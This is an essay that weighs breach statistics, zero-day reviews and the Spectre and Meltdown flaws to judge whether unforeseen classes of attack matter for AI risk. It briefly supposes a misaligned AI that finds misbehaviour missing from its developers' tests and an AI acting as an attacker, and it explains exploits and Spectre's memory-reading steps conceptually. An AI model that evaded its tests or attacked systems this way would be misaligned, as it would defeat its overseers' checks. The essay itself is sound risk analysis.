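# Do attackers use new classes of attack or old ones? The security record and what it implies for AI risk

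## The sceptical argument and the terms it needs

Computer security researchers sort attacks into families by their underlying cause. Most flaws they find belong to known families, but occasionally someone finds a new family. Spectre is a famous example. In January 2018, researchers at universities and technology firms published details of Spectre and a related flaw, Meltdown. Pressman and Hackett (2018) reported in *Data Sheet—Meltdown and Spectre Security Attacks Haunt Chip Industry* that the pair affected the processors in almost all computers. Both flaws come from a speed-up in which a processor runs ahead of the program it is executing and discards the work it does not need. The discarded work leaves traces from which an attacker can read secrets.

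Meanwhile, intruders kept breaking in much as they had before. Verizon's *2019 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly compilation of incidents from dozens of organisations, covers breaches from around the time Spectre became public. Of these breaches, 32% involved phishing (messages that trick people into giving something away), 29% involved stolen login details, and at most 6% involved exploiting a software flaw of any kind. Attackers who did exploit flaws often chose old ones. CISA's *Top 10 Routinely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued with the FBI in May 2020, lists the flaws that attackers exploited most between 2016 and 2019. It includes a Microsoft Office flaw from 2012 that Chinese state hackers were still using frequently in December 2019, but not Spectre or Meltdown.

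This contrast is the basis of a sceptical argument about artificial intelligence. One reason to worry about advanced AI is that its developers can test only for the failures they have thought of. The sceptic accepts that there are failures nobody has thought of, but replies that in computer security, where people have kept records for years, such failures have done little of the damage, and that AI is unlikely to be different. To judge that reply, we need to define some terms, including "novel", which security writers use to mean quite different things.

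### Flaws, exploits and classes

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone do what its owner meant to forbid. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, says on its reference page *Vulnerability* that a vulnerability allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Because the policy can be implicit, the owner need not have written the rule down. A vulnerability can also exist without a programming mistake, since CERT/CC counts design decisions, configuration and unexpected interactions between systems among the causes. Spectre, for example, works even against error-free programs that follow best practice, according to *Meltdown and Spectre*, the discoverers' website about the two flaws.

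An exploit is a working method or program that makes use of a vulnerability. Suppose a program sets aside sixteen bytes of memory for a user's name, then copies in whatever the user types without checking the length. A forty-byte name will overwrite the adjacent memory. If that memory holds the address of the instruction the program should run next, an attacker can choose the extra bytes so that the program jumps to the attacker's own instructions. The missing length check is the vulnerability, and the attacker's forty bytes are the exploit.

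This is a buffer overflow, a mistake that programmers have been making and attackers have been exploiting for decades. The attacks that depend on it form an attack class, a family of attacks that share one underlying cause. (The corresponding family of flaws is called a "bug class".) Buffer overflows belong to a larger and equally old family, memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. Another kind of memory corruption is use-after-free, where a program returns a piece of memory to the system but keeps using it, even though something else may now be stored there. Maddie Stone of Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for unpatched flaws, described memory corruption as the standard way of attacking software over the last few decades (Stone, *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*).

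A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before its vendor has published a fix. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for Google's annual count. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used the term more broadly when it announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days. It meant flaws previously unknown to the software's developers, whether or not anyone had attacked with them. Under Google's definition, such a flaw does not count until an attacker uses it. Google's definition is clearly better for a question about what attackers do, and comparing a laboratory's total with Google's can easily mislead.

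An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public or patched but still works against systems whose owners have not updated them. The Office flaw from 2012 was an n-day for years. Such flaws stay useful to attackers because updating is a nuisance for administrators, who have to keep systems running and check that the patch does not break anything else.

Finally, an attack is "in the wild" when someone uses it against real victims, rather than just showing in a laboratory that it works. Outsiders cannot always tell the difference. About a month after researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, a testing organisation listed almost 140 files related to the two flaws, and reports of malware followed. Grooten (2018), in *There is no evidence in-the-wild malware is using Meltdown or Spectre*, looked up some of the files and found names such as "MeltdownTest.exe", which a criminal is unlikely to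 choose. Most were apparently proofs of concept, programs that people write to demonstrate a flaw or to check whether their own machine has it.

### What "novel" can mean

Suppose somebody finds another missing length check tomorrow, in a popular PDF reader. Nobody knew about it, no patch exists, and it could do great harm. It is novel in one sense, but it is a new instance of a class that everyone in the field knows, and defenders already have tools that look for such mistakes and others that make them harder to exploit. Security researchers find new instances all the time. A new class, which is much rarer, is a kind of failure that defenders had not listed and that their existing assurances therefore did not cover.

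AI laboratories often use "novel" to describe new instances. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, recall that Anthropic had Mythos Preview search for "novel zero-days", by which they mean flaws nobody had found before. The company's Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, likewise moved to "novel real-world security tasks" because, as Anthropic explained, a model that reproduces a published vulnerability may be remembering the answer. This is the right sense of the word for measuring a model's skill, since a flaw that was in no training data is a fair test even if it is another buffer overflow. But it doesn't tell readers whether the model has found any new class, and someone who sees both "thousands of zero-days" and "novel" could easily suppose that it has found many new classes.

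An exploit can be new even when the flaw it uses is not. Stone separates the vulnerability from the exploitation method, which is how an attacker makes use of the vulnerability. Of the two zero-days from 2021 that she singled out as novel, one rested on what she called a classic integer overflow, a familiar arithmetic mistake, and only what the attackers built on top of it was new. Charrier and colleagues describe the flaws of 2025 as "known, yet prolific, problems" but also report that spyware vendors found "novel techniques" for getting past new defences on phones. These findings are compatible, because a new method can defeat a particular defence without relying on a new kind of flaw.

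Where one class of attack ends and the next begins is partly a matter of choice. Classes can be so broad that no attack is ever new, since every attack is somebody doing what the owner forbade, or so narrow that each flaw is a class of its own. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) presented Spectre as a new class, although it gets data out through a side channel, and researchers had been extracting secrets that way since the late 1990s. A side channel is an observable by-product of a computation, such as the time it takes. The test of whether existing assurances covered the attack supports calling it new. Designers had assumed that a processor's wrong guesses carried no security risk, because the processor undoes them. Spectre broke that assumption, and so defeated both the separation between programs that operating systems maintain and some countermeasures that engineers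 had built against earlier side-channel attacks.

Much of the sceptic's case depends on what "novel" means. If it means a new instance, attackers use novel flaws constantly. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in 2025. The claim that attackers rarely use novel attacks is plausible only for new classes, and perhaps for new methods.

### The argument the sceptic answers

The worry about unimagined failures is simple, and it applies to any system that people certify by testing.

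1. Tests cover only the failures that someone has thought of.
2. New classes of failure have turned up before, and have overturned assurances that people had good reason to trust.
3. So the fact that an AI system passes every known test does not show that it is safe.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot will help someone make a weapon. It tries all the known jailbreaks (inputs that get a chatbot to produce what its developer trained it to refuse), and the chatbot refuses each time. The company still does not know whether a new jailbreak would work. Developers face the same problem when they suspect that a system is misaligned (pursuing aims they did not intend). They can check for every form of misbehaviour on their list, but a capable system might find one that is not there.

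Spectre supports the claim about overturned assurances rather well. Before 2018, an engineer who promised that one program could not read another's memory was relying on the best understanding available, but the promise was false. Communications of the ACM reported that the design features behind the attack had been in use since the 1990s, so the promise had been false for a long time. More of the same testing would not have helped, because nobody was testing for leaks from work the processor had discarded.

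The conclusion concerns only what a clean test result can prove. It leaves open how likely an unlisted failure is and how much damage one would do, so a sceptic can accept every step of the argument and still think it should have little influence on where people spend their time and money.

### The sceptic's reply

The reply, set out as premises and a conclusion, goes like this.

1. Attackers rarely use new classes.
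2. Harm follows use, not possibility. A kind of attack that nobody carries out hurts nobody.
3. AI is like other systems in this respect.
4. So effort belongs on known failures.

Security professionals reason this way about ordinary software, and they are often right to. CISA recommended a patching campaign partly because it would focus "scarce defensive resources on the observed activities of foreign adversaries". Grooten rated the patches for Spectre and Meltdown as less urgent than a forthcoming one for Flash Player, then a common browser add-on, because malware had actually used the Flash flaw. An administrator with little time in February 2018 would have done well to follow his ranking.

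The claim that attackers rarely use new classes of attack is empirical. It can be tested against breach statistics, reviews of zero-days and the histories of particular new classes, including any that criminals took up quickly. All of this evidence is limited to attacks that somebody noticed. Verizon calls its own data a convenience sample. Stone asked whether researchers keep seeing the same kinds of flaw because those are the kinds they know how to detect, and she left the question open. The problem is acute for Spectre, because exploiting it leaves no traces in traditional log files. The evidence can directly establish that new classes are rarely observed, but concluding that they are rarely used requires a further argument.

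The reason new classes are rare also matters. CISA observes that exploiting a public flaw often takes fewer resources than a zero-day does. If attackers stick to old methods because they take fewer resources, their habits could change once defenders make those methods harder to use. Stone would count that as progress, since she expects attackers to need new bug classes and methods that nobody has seen when zero-days are really hard. So the present rarity of new classes may depend on how many old holes are still open, and a sceptic's recommendation to close them could make that rarity a less reliable guide to future attacks. Evidence on the resources attacks require, and on where attackers go after an easy route closes, is directly relevant here.

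For the sceptic's argument to work, "harm follows use" must mean that how often attackers use a class of attack is a fair guide to the harm it does. The weaker reading, that an unused exploit steals nothing, is trivially true but not enough for the argument. The stronger claim is empirical and doubtful, because a count of breaches gives a small theft and a national emergency the same weight. More breach reports will not settle whether frequencies are a useful guide to catastrophes, because that is partly a statistical question.

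The claim that AI is like other systems rests on two analogies. In the first, AI is the target, as when people try to jailbreak a chatbot, and the sceptic can cite records of what those people do. In the second, AI is the attacker. This analogy assumes more, because the attackers behind the existing record were people with budgets, deadlines and employers. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware activity covered in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) involved techniques with at most one known precedent, which gives the sceptic some support. But those attackers were human criminals using AI as a tool, and the data end in November 2025. Closer evidence comes from AI systems that attacked real or realistic targets in 2026, and from laboratory optimisers, which are search or training processes that keep whatever scores best on a measure, however the score was reached.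 Neither shows what a capable misaligned AI would do, and anyone who extends the human attackers' record to such a system is assuming that it would face similar constraints and make similar choices.

The conclusion about effort also requires that past attacks be a good guide to where the next hour of work will prevent the most harm, an assumption the numbered version leaves out. CISA could assume this because it was watching particular adversaries and had recorded their habits for years. No such record exists for an AI system more capable than any yet deployed.

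## How recorded breaches begin

Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party, so an attack that only knocks a website offline does not qualify. Exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way in, beginning 31% of the breaches, up from 20% the year before. Credential abuse (logging in with somebody else's details), previously the most common, fell from 22% to 13%. Ordinary phishing stayed at 16%.

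Almost a hundred organisations, including forensics firms, police forces and insurers, supply the cases, and Verizon adds its own investigations and attacks that victims have disclosed publicly. Coders translate each case into a shared vocabulary called VERIS, which records who acted, what they did, which assets they affected and what harm followed. If a criminal exploits a flaw in a company's remote-access server, copies some passwords, uses them to log in to other machines and encrypts the files, the coder records an exploited vulnerability, stolen credentials and ransomware for that one breach. The figures on entry routes count only the earliest identifiable action in each breach, and they exclude breaches that began with an employee's mistake or misuse of access.

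Some of the change from the year before comes from how Verizon counted breaches. It began to track pretexting as a separate entry route. In pretexting, the attacker poses as someone else in a live exchange, for example as a caller from the IT help desk. Without that addition, credential abuse would have been 16% rather than 13%. The pool of cases also changed. The previous report covered 12,195 breaches, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, and much of the growth since then came from new contributors and from bulk data on large extortion and espionage campaigns. A single campaign against one popular product can produce many nearly identical breaches, so the jump to 31% need not mean that the typical attacker's habits changed that much.

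Still, exploits also led in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), for the sixth year in a row, and their share was almost the same, at 32% of intrusions. Mandiant is a Google-owned firm that victims hire to investigate intrusions, and it is not on Verizon's list of contributors. Its sample is narrower, since *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) covers only targeted attacks that the firm investigated during 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that voice phishing came second, at 11% of the investigations in which Mandiant could identify a route. SecurityWeek lists the next most common routes as prior compromise (using access that another intruder has already gained) at 10%, stolen credentials at 9% and email phishing at 6%.

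Attackers' habits can clearly shift a good deal within a few years. Exploits played a part in at most 6% of breaches in Verizon's 2019 report and in 32% in its 2026 report, although the contributors changed in between. Telling whether attackers used new classes of attack requires evidence about the flaws themselves, because in these percentages an exploit for an entirely new class of flaw would count the same as one for a ten-year-old buffer overflow.

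### Old flaws and slow repairs

Verizon attributes the rise mainly to a failure to patch known flaws. In its press release for the report, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon adds that attackers are using AI to turn known flaws into working attacks within hours rather than months. Verizon does not divide the 31% into n-days and zero-days, so the evidence for its reading is indirect, but there is quite a lot of it.

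Most of that evidence concerns CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. These are the flaws an administrator has most reason to fix. In data from more than 13,000 organisations, Verizon found that owners had fully fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws that scanners detected on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before. They had left 16% entirely unfixed and had patched the rest on only some machines. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

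Part of the explanation is that organisations have more flaws to patch. The median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. There also seems to be a limit on how fast organisations can patch. In each of the four years Verizon compared, at least 60% of detected KEV flaws were still open after a week. In 2025, 35% were still open after four weeks, so an attacker with an exploit for a published flaw can usually find plenty of targets.

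Attackers take advantage of this for years. Verizon looked at 991 KEV flaws with detectable attack activity in the previous twelve months. Nearly half were attacked on 96% of days on average, and four-fifths of those had been public since before 2024. Criminals who sell access to hacked networks were also offering entry through ProxyShell and ProxyLogon, two sets of flaws in Microsoft's email server, mostly two to three years after the flaws were disclosed.

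Some evidence points to zero-days instead. Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), a vendor's summary of Mandiant's findings, gives the average time to exploit as minus seven days, which would mean that the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch. Verizon's own month-by-month review of 2025 cites an analysis in which attackers had used 29% of KEV flaws before public disclosure. However, both figures are calculated per flaw, while the 31% is a share of breaches. If attackers hit one company the week before a patch comes out and five hundred companies that were slow to patch over the following year, the flaw has a negative time to exploit, yet nearly all its victims were breached through an n-day. It is therefore plausible that known, unpatched flaws account for most of the rise even if more flaws now start out as zero-days, though the published figures do not prove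 it.

A zero-day can belong to a very old class of flaw, so the split between n-days and zero-days matters less to the sceptic's argument than the kinds of mistake that cause the flaws.

### The kinds of flaw on the government's list

The non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of the underlying mistakes that cause vulnerabilities. Verizon used it to classify the KEV flaws that scanners had detected in 12,208 organisations. These were the five most widespread families of mistakes.

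| Family of flaw | What goes wrong | Organisations with at least one such KEV flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program reads or writes memory it should not | 89% |
| Access control | The program fails to check who may do what | 85% |
| Resource lifecycle management | The program mishandles the creation, use or release of a resource | 80% |
| Improper neutralisation | The program passes on special characters without making them harmless | 77% |
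| File handling | The program lets an outsider influence which file it uses | 77% |

The percentages count organisations, so one old memory flaw in a widely used operating system is enough to put nearly every company in the top row. The table shows that old families of flaw are nearly everywhere among the vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, but not that memory corruption makes up 89% of the catalogue or of attacks. Verizon finds it exasperating that these old flaws are still so common, and points out that a famous tutorial on exploiting buffer overflows came out in 1996.

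KEV also gives a rough minimum for the share of published vulnerabilities that attackers ever use. It held 1,526 entries in February 2026, well under 1% of the several hundred thousand vulnerabilities in CVE, the public register. The true share must be higher, because a flaw enters KEV only once somebody has noticed attacks on it, and some exploited flaws never receive a CVE number. It is hard to say how much higher, because estimates depend on whose sensors one trusts and how much of the internet those sensors cover.

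Even if the share were several times larger, most published flaws would go unused, which supports the sceptic. Verizon suggests that this is partly because attackers have limited labour for writing exploits and maintaining the infrastructure that scans for victims. It also warns that AI tools for finding flaws and writing exploits could overturn the assumption that labour limits attackers.

### How common could an unseen class be?

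If someone searches a large set of breaches for a particular class of attack and finds no cases, the class might still occur, but too rarely to have appeared in the sample. A short calculation gives the largest share of breaches it could plausibly account for.

Let *p* be the true share of breaches that involve the class. A breach picked at random has a probability of 1 − *p* of not involving it, so the probability that *n* such breaches all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

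(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 22,000 breaches, the bound is 3/22,000, or about 0.014% (one breach in roughly 7,300). If the calculation applied as it stands, it would strongly support the sceptic's claim that any class of attack nobody found is rare.

Now suppose that investigators would have recognised only one in every hundred cases. The share of breaches that involve the class and also get recognised is then *p*/100, and this share must be below 3/22,000. The bound on *p* becomes 300/22,000, or about 1.4%, which is one breach in 73. A dataset of this size could contain 300 such breaches without investigators recognising any of them.

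The recognition rate of one in a hundred is only an illustration. The rate must be close to 100% for ransomware, because the victim is told about the attack, but it could be close to zero for an attack that leaves nothing in ordinary logs. The bound would then be almost useless. We can't estimate the rate from breach data, because we would also need to count the attacks that nobody recognised.

The formula also assumes that the breaches are independent random draws, and they aren't. If the 22,000 breaches came from 1,000 campaigns, each using one method against many victims, the relevant *n* would be nearer 1,000 and the bound about 0.3%, even with perfect recognition. More fundamentally, Verizon does not report having searched its cases for new classes. The 0.014% is the lowest bound the dataset could support if someone had done that search and found none, and it would limit only how often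 new classes occur, not how much harm they cause.

### Why a new class might go unrecorded

Many intrusions are missing from the datasets because, as Verizon acknowledges, many breaches go unreported and victims are unaware of many more. Those that are discovered can take a long time to find. In the cases Mandiant investigated, the median intruder had been inside for 14 days, but the median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities. These medians leave out intruders who were never detected, and the most skilled attackers are probably the most likely to be missing.

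Victims notice some breaches but cannot explain them. Verizon leaves unknown values out of its samples, so its percentages for entry routes cover only the breaches where someone worked out how the intruder got in. It also accepts a case only if the contributor can name at least one broad category of action, such as hacking or malware. These rules are reasonable, but the omissions are unlikely to be random. Investigators look for the traces that known attacks leave, so a company that lost data to an unfamiliar kind of attack is more likely than most to end up with no explanation, and its case is then more likely to be left out of the figures.

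A recorded case still needs a label. VERIS has specific entries for some established methods, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. It cannot have an entry for a class that nobody has described. A coder classifying such an attack would probably choose the general entry for an exploited vulnerability, or "Other". In the 2026 report, "Other" was the second most common kind of action, ahead of stolen credentials at 36%. Verizon says the category contains nothing exotic, only hacking and malware that contributors saw too little of to classify. That is very likely true of nearly all these cases, but contributors who could not classify an attack for that reason could not rule out a new class either.

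The company's reviewers also favor ordinary explanations: "when we hear hooves, we think horses, not zebras". Odd results in a dataset like this are usually collection errors, so the rule will make the annual statistics more accurate. It also makes the first few cases of something new less likely to stand out.

The figure of less than 2.5% for rare techniques among AI-assisted attackers has the same limitation. Anthropic classified malicious users' activity on its models using ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of known attack techniques, and Verizon counted how many known pieces of malware use each technique. "Rare" here means uncommon within the catalogue. A technique missing from the catalogue would have been put under the nearest existing heading or left out.

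## What reviews of zero-days in use have found

Reviews of zero-days leave out most ordinary criminals, who make up most of the attackers in breach totals and have little reason to try anything original. To use a zero-day, an attacker has to find an unknown flaw and build a working exploit for it, or pay someone who has, which takes skill and money. These attackers should therefore be the most likely to use new classes of attack. Reviewers also look for the mistake that caused each flaw, which nobody does for a set of 22,000 breaches.

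The reviews are best at showing whether attackers invent new classes of attack themselves. If they do, the first flaw they exploit will be a zero-day, because vendors don't yet know to fix that kind of flaw. If researchers publish the class first, as they did with Spectre, attackers who use it later may be exploiting n-days, which these reviews mostly exclude.

### Project Zero's reviews

Project Zero has tracked zero-days used in the wild since 2014 and has analysed them as a group since 2019. Stone (2020) counted 20 for 2019. Of these, 63% were memory corruption bugs, and half of those were use-after-free bugs.

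Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* found that 6 of the year's 24 zero-days were variants, meaning close relatives of a flaw that had already been disclosed. A variant may be the same mistake in a neighbouring piece of code, or the original flaw reached by a path that the patch left open. Some of the six exploits differed from earlier ones by only a line or two of code.

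Her clearest example is an old JavaScript engine in Internet Explorer. Its garbage collector frees memory that a script has stopped using. It must track every variable to do this safely, and in some situations it missed a few. A malicious script could therefore make the engine free memory that the script still referred to, which is a use-after-free. Google discovered attackers exploiting this mistake in December 2018. In September 2019 they were exploiting it again, through the engine's sorting function. Microsoft's patch did not work, and its second attempt in November left another path open, which attackers were using by January 2020. Google attributed all of these exploits to a single group, which had used the same exploitation method every time.

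The other cases were similar. An exploit for a Windows printing flaw worked like one from 2019, except that it sent a different type of message. A flaw in FreeType, a library that draws fonts, was in the same function as one Project Zero reported in 2014. Stone doubted that attackers had used one of the six, a Firefox flaw, because nobody could find a way to trigger it without shutting down the process. She kept it on the list because Mozilla had marked it as exploited.

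The review of 2021 best supports the sceptic. Of the 58 zero-days that Stone examined, 39 were memory corruption bugs, including 17 cases of use-after-free. She found all but two of the 58 unremarkable, and both exceptions were part of FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones through Apple's iMessage.

Both belonged to known classes. One was the integer overflow mentioned earlier, where only the exploitation technique was new. The other escaped from a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain the damage if an attacker takes over a program. Attackers usually escape from sandboxes with memory corruption, but these attackers used only logic bugs, which are mistakes in a program's rules rather than in its handling of memory. Stone was impressed because she had seen this only a few times in real attacks, but logic bugs themselves are an old class.

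Some of the 58 flaws were arguably not even new. Linux developers had discussed one of the Android flaws on their mailing list in 2016, and someone had written a patch that was never merged. But attackers may have used more new techniques than Stone could see. Only 5 of the 58 flaws had a publicly available exploit sample, so for most of them she could study the flaw but not how attackers had exploited it. Her finding is therefore much better supported for classes of flaw than for techniques.

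Variants made up a larger share of zero-days in 2022. Stone (2022) reported that at least 9 of the 18 zero-days detected by mid-June were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. Four were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2021. For the whole of 2022, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports that 17 of 41 zero-days were variants.

The share of zero-days that were variants of known vulnerabilities rose from 25% in 2020 to 41% in 2022. Attackers may have become less original, but Google lists other possible causes. Defenders may have become better at recognising variants or at catching attacks that use them, and vendors may have been patching less thoroughly. Google thinks the answer is probably a combination. The variant share doesn't measure novelty, because a zero-day with no known close relative, like the other 24 from 2022, can still belong to an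 old class. A buffer overflow in a program where nobody had found one before is an example.

Google also noticed that separate attackers and defensive researchers were increasingly finding the same flaws independently, and suggests that they get similar ideas from reading the same published research. This is some further evidence for the sceptic, since attackers inventing their own classes of attack would presumably find the same flaws less often.

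### The counts for 2025 and 2026

Google's Threat Intelligence Group now does the yearly count. Charrier and colleagues recorded 90 zero-days for 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record 100 in 2023. Roughly 35% of the 2025 zero-days were memory-safety flaws, about half the share in Stone's review of 2021.

The two reviews cover different software, so they don't show that memory corruption halved in four years. Project Zero counted flaws in the kinds of product it researched itself, such as browsers and operating systems. In the 2025 count, 43 of the 90 flaws were in enterprise technology, which includes business software, firewalls and remote-access equipment. Attackers on these products often used command injection, in which a program passes an outsider's text to the operating system, which runs part of it as a command. They also exploited deserialisation, in which a program turns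 stored or transmitted data back into a working object. If the program accepts such data from anyone, an attacker can send an object that runs the attacker's code. Charrier and colleagues point out that both kinds of flaw often give reliable control of a machine without the difficulties of exploiting memory corruption.

One exploit the group collected, for a SonicWall remote-access appliance, shows how ordinary the parts of an attack can be. The attackers first got an administrator's session through a weakness in how the appliance generated login tokens. They then sent it a forged Java object, made with a well-known public tool for attacking deserialisation. SonicWall had already patched both flaws. Only the last step, which gave the attackers full control, used a zero-day. It was in an internal service that ran files without checking for a valid signature.

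The best candidate for a new class in 2025 was an Android flaw that let attackers escape from Chrome's sandbox. They hid a malicious object inside a notification and sent it to a system service, where unpacking it caused a use-after-free. Charrier and colleagues write that this "specific vulnerability class and attack vector may be new publicly", although they had seen attackers take the same route with older flaws. The flaw is memory corruption under the broad definition of a class, but it could count as new under a narrower one, which would make one zero-day in 90.

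The attackers Google could identify were well funded enough for the argument to hold. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that Google attributed 42 of the 90. Commercial spyware vendors definitely or probably used 18, state espionage groups 15 and financially motivated criminals 9. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* counts only the firm attributions, which are 15 for spyware vendors and 12 for states, including seven for China. Clement Lecigne of Google told The Record that most of the spyware vendors it tracks sell mainly to governments, so governments probably paid for the use of about four-fifths of the zero-days that Google could attribute. The criminals included a group that exploited Oracle's business software weeks before a patch existed and then sent extortion emails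 to executives at companies that used it.

Only partial counts exist for 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers the months to August. Attackers exploited an average of 11 zero-days a month in that period, up from 8 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). That comes to about 88 in eight months, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Google's researchers think n-days account for most of the overall growth in exploitation.

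*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), from the security firm VulnCheck, lists 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities for the first half of the year. Attackers had exploited 116 of them (23%) by the day each flaw's entry appeared in the CVE register, compared with 29% in 2025. This is a looser test than exploitation before a patch, and the count includes many flaws in plug-ins for WordPress, the website software.

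These totals show how active attackers were, but not whether they did anything new. In a small sample of exploited Chrome flaws, all five were familiar kinds of memory error. *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that the latest was a use-after-free. *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (International Business Times, 2026) describes four of the previous seven: another use-after-free, two cases of reading or writing outside the permitted memory, and one in which the browser kept using its place in a list after the list had changed.

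### The detection deficit

These reviews, like breach data, cover only the attacks that somebody recognised, so they may undercount new classes of attack, which are the most likely to be missed.

Stone raised this objection herself in the first review. She had expected to write about technical trends in the zero-days of 2019, but found that the security community was so bad at detecting zero-days that the data could not support significant conclusions. Project Zero called this the detection deficit.

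She had good evidence for it. More than half of the 2019 zero-days were in Microsoft products, even though Apple's and Google's systems ran most of the world's devices. Stone thought the most likely reason was that defenders had been building detection tools for Windows for longer, and that outside firms could install their tools on it, which they mostly can't do on phones. Between 2014 and 2019 nobody publicly reported catching a sample of an Android zero-day exploit, although people in the industry knew that such exploits existed. Detection also depended on very few people. Lecigne was credited with seven of the year's finds and the security firm Kaspersky with four, which together made up more than half.

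The bias probably also affects which types of flaw are detected. A use-after-free looks much the same as it did ten years ago, so a detector that recognises one has a fair chance of recognising the next. Logic bugs are harder to recognise this way because each depends on the design of a particular component and rarely resembles the previous one. Exploits for memory corruption also tend to be less reliable than those for logic bugs, and a failed attempt can crash a program and attract attention. Stone suspected that memory corruption might be over-represented for these reasons, though she could not show it.

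How much this matters depends on whether detectors miss some kinds of attack more than others. If none of the 58 zero-days from 2021 belonged to a new class, the formula used above for breaches gives an upper bound of about 5% on the share from new classes, or one new-class zero-day for every 19 familiar ones. If detectors missed nine-tenths of all zero-days, but missed every kind equally, the bound would stay at 5%. If they were a tenth as likely to catch a new-class zero-day as a familiar one, the bound would rise to ten new-class zero-days for every 19 familiar ones, or about a third of the total. Nobody knows how the detection rates actually compare, so the reviews alone cannot rule out that undetected attacks from new classes make up a substantial share of the zero-days in use.

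Defenders saw far more in 2021 than before, however, which made that year something like a natural experiment. The count of zero-days found in use rose from 25 to 58 in one year, which Stone attributed mainly to better detection and disclosure rather than to more attacks. The number of separate people and organisations reporting zero-days doubled from 10 to 20. Vendors found 17 in their own products, up from 5. Apple and Google's Android team had also begun to state in their security notices when attackers were already exploiting a flaw. Without those labels, the public would probably never have heard about 12 of the 58, because the people who reported them wanted to stay anonymous. Google later raised the total for 2021 to 69.

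The jump confirmed that the earlier counts had depended as much on how well defenders detected zero-days as on how often attackers used them. But it also gave the sceptic some support. If the zero-days that defenders had been missing were much stranger than the ones they had been catching, a sample more than twice as large should have contained many strange ones. It contained two that impressed Stone, and neither came from a new class.

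This only partly answers the objection. Somebody had already detected the 12 flaws that came to light through labels, so they show what defenders had kept quiet about rather than what they could not detect. The extra people hunting for zero-days in 2021 may also have been looking for the same patterns as everyone else.

Exploits whose discovery did not depend on recognising a pattern would be better evidence. The one Android zero-day of 2019 is an example, because researchers learned of it from documents rather than by catching the exploit. The Linux kernel's developers already knew about the flaw, which fits the sceptic's account, but this is a single case.

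Stone thought public research suggested that attackers could succeed with known classes of flaw most of the time, but she would still have expected a few surprises among the 58 cases from 2021. The reviews show that well-funded attackers often succeed with old classes, since every detected case is an example. They give weaker support to the claim that such attackers hardly ever use new ones.

The claim is weakest for targets that defenders can barely observe. Google reported no exploits from 2022 that worked without any action by the victim, but said it knew that several attackers had them. Such exploits can run before the phone shows any sign of an incoming message. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in edge devices, such as routers and firewalls at the boundary of a network. They think this is an undercount, because most of these devices cannot run the software that detects intrusions.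 Stone's list of places where nobody had yet found a zero-day in use included cloud services, the chips that connect phones to mobile networks, and processors.

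## Spectre and Meltdown: a famous new class with almost no observed use

Spectre and Meltdown are the sceptic's best example among attacks on processors, because few new classes of attack have had more publicity. The discoverers published working methods, and *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023) refers to hundreds of papers on the variants that followed. Yet there is almost no sign that anyone has used these attacks on a real victim. Whether other new classes will also go unused depends on why attackers left this one alone, which depends on how the attacks work.

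### How the attacks read memory

Fetching a value from main memory can take a processor several hundred clock cycles. To avoid waiting, processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small and much faster memory. They also use speculative execution. When a program reaches a branch that depends on a value that has not arrived yet, the processor predicts which way the branch will go, based on what happened earlier, and starts executing the instructions on that path. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and continues from the right place, but it does not undo changes to the cache.

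Kocher and colleagues demonstrated the simplest attack on a program with a list of 16 entries. The program checks that a requested position is on the list, reads the entry there, and uses it to look something up in a second table. The attacker wants to learn a secret byte stored elsewhere in the program's memory.

1. The attacker requests valid positions several times, so that the processor comes to predict that the check will pass.
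2. The attacker pushes the list's length out of the cache, so that the next check has to wait for main memory.
3. The attacker requests a position far outside the list, chosen so that it lands on the secret byte. The processor predicts that the check will pass and reads the byte. Suppose its value is 84, the code for the letter T.
4. Still working ahead, the processor looks up entry 84 in the second table, which puts a copy of that entry in the cache.
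5. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards the byte and everything it computed from it, but entry 84 stays in the cache.
6. The attacker times a read of each of the table's 256 entries, one for every value a byte can have. Entry 84 comes back much faster than the rest, so the secret byte is 84.

The attacker then repeats this for the next byte.

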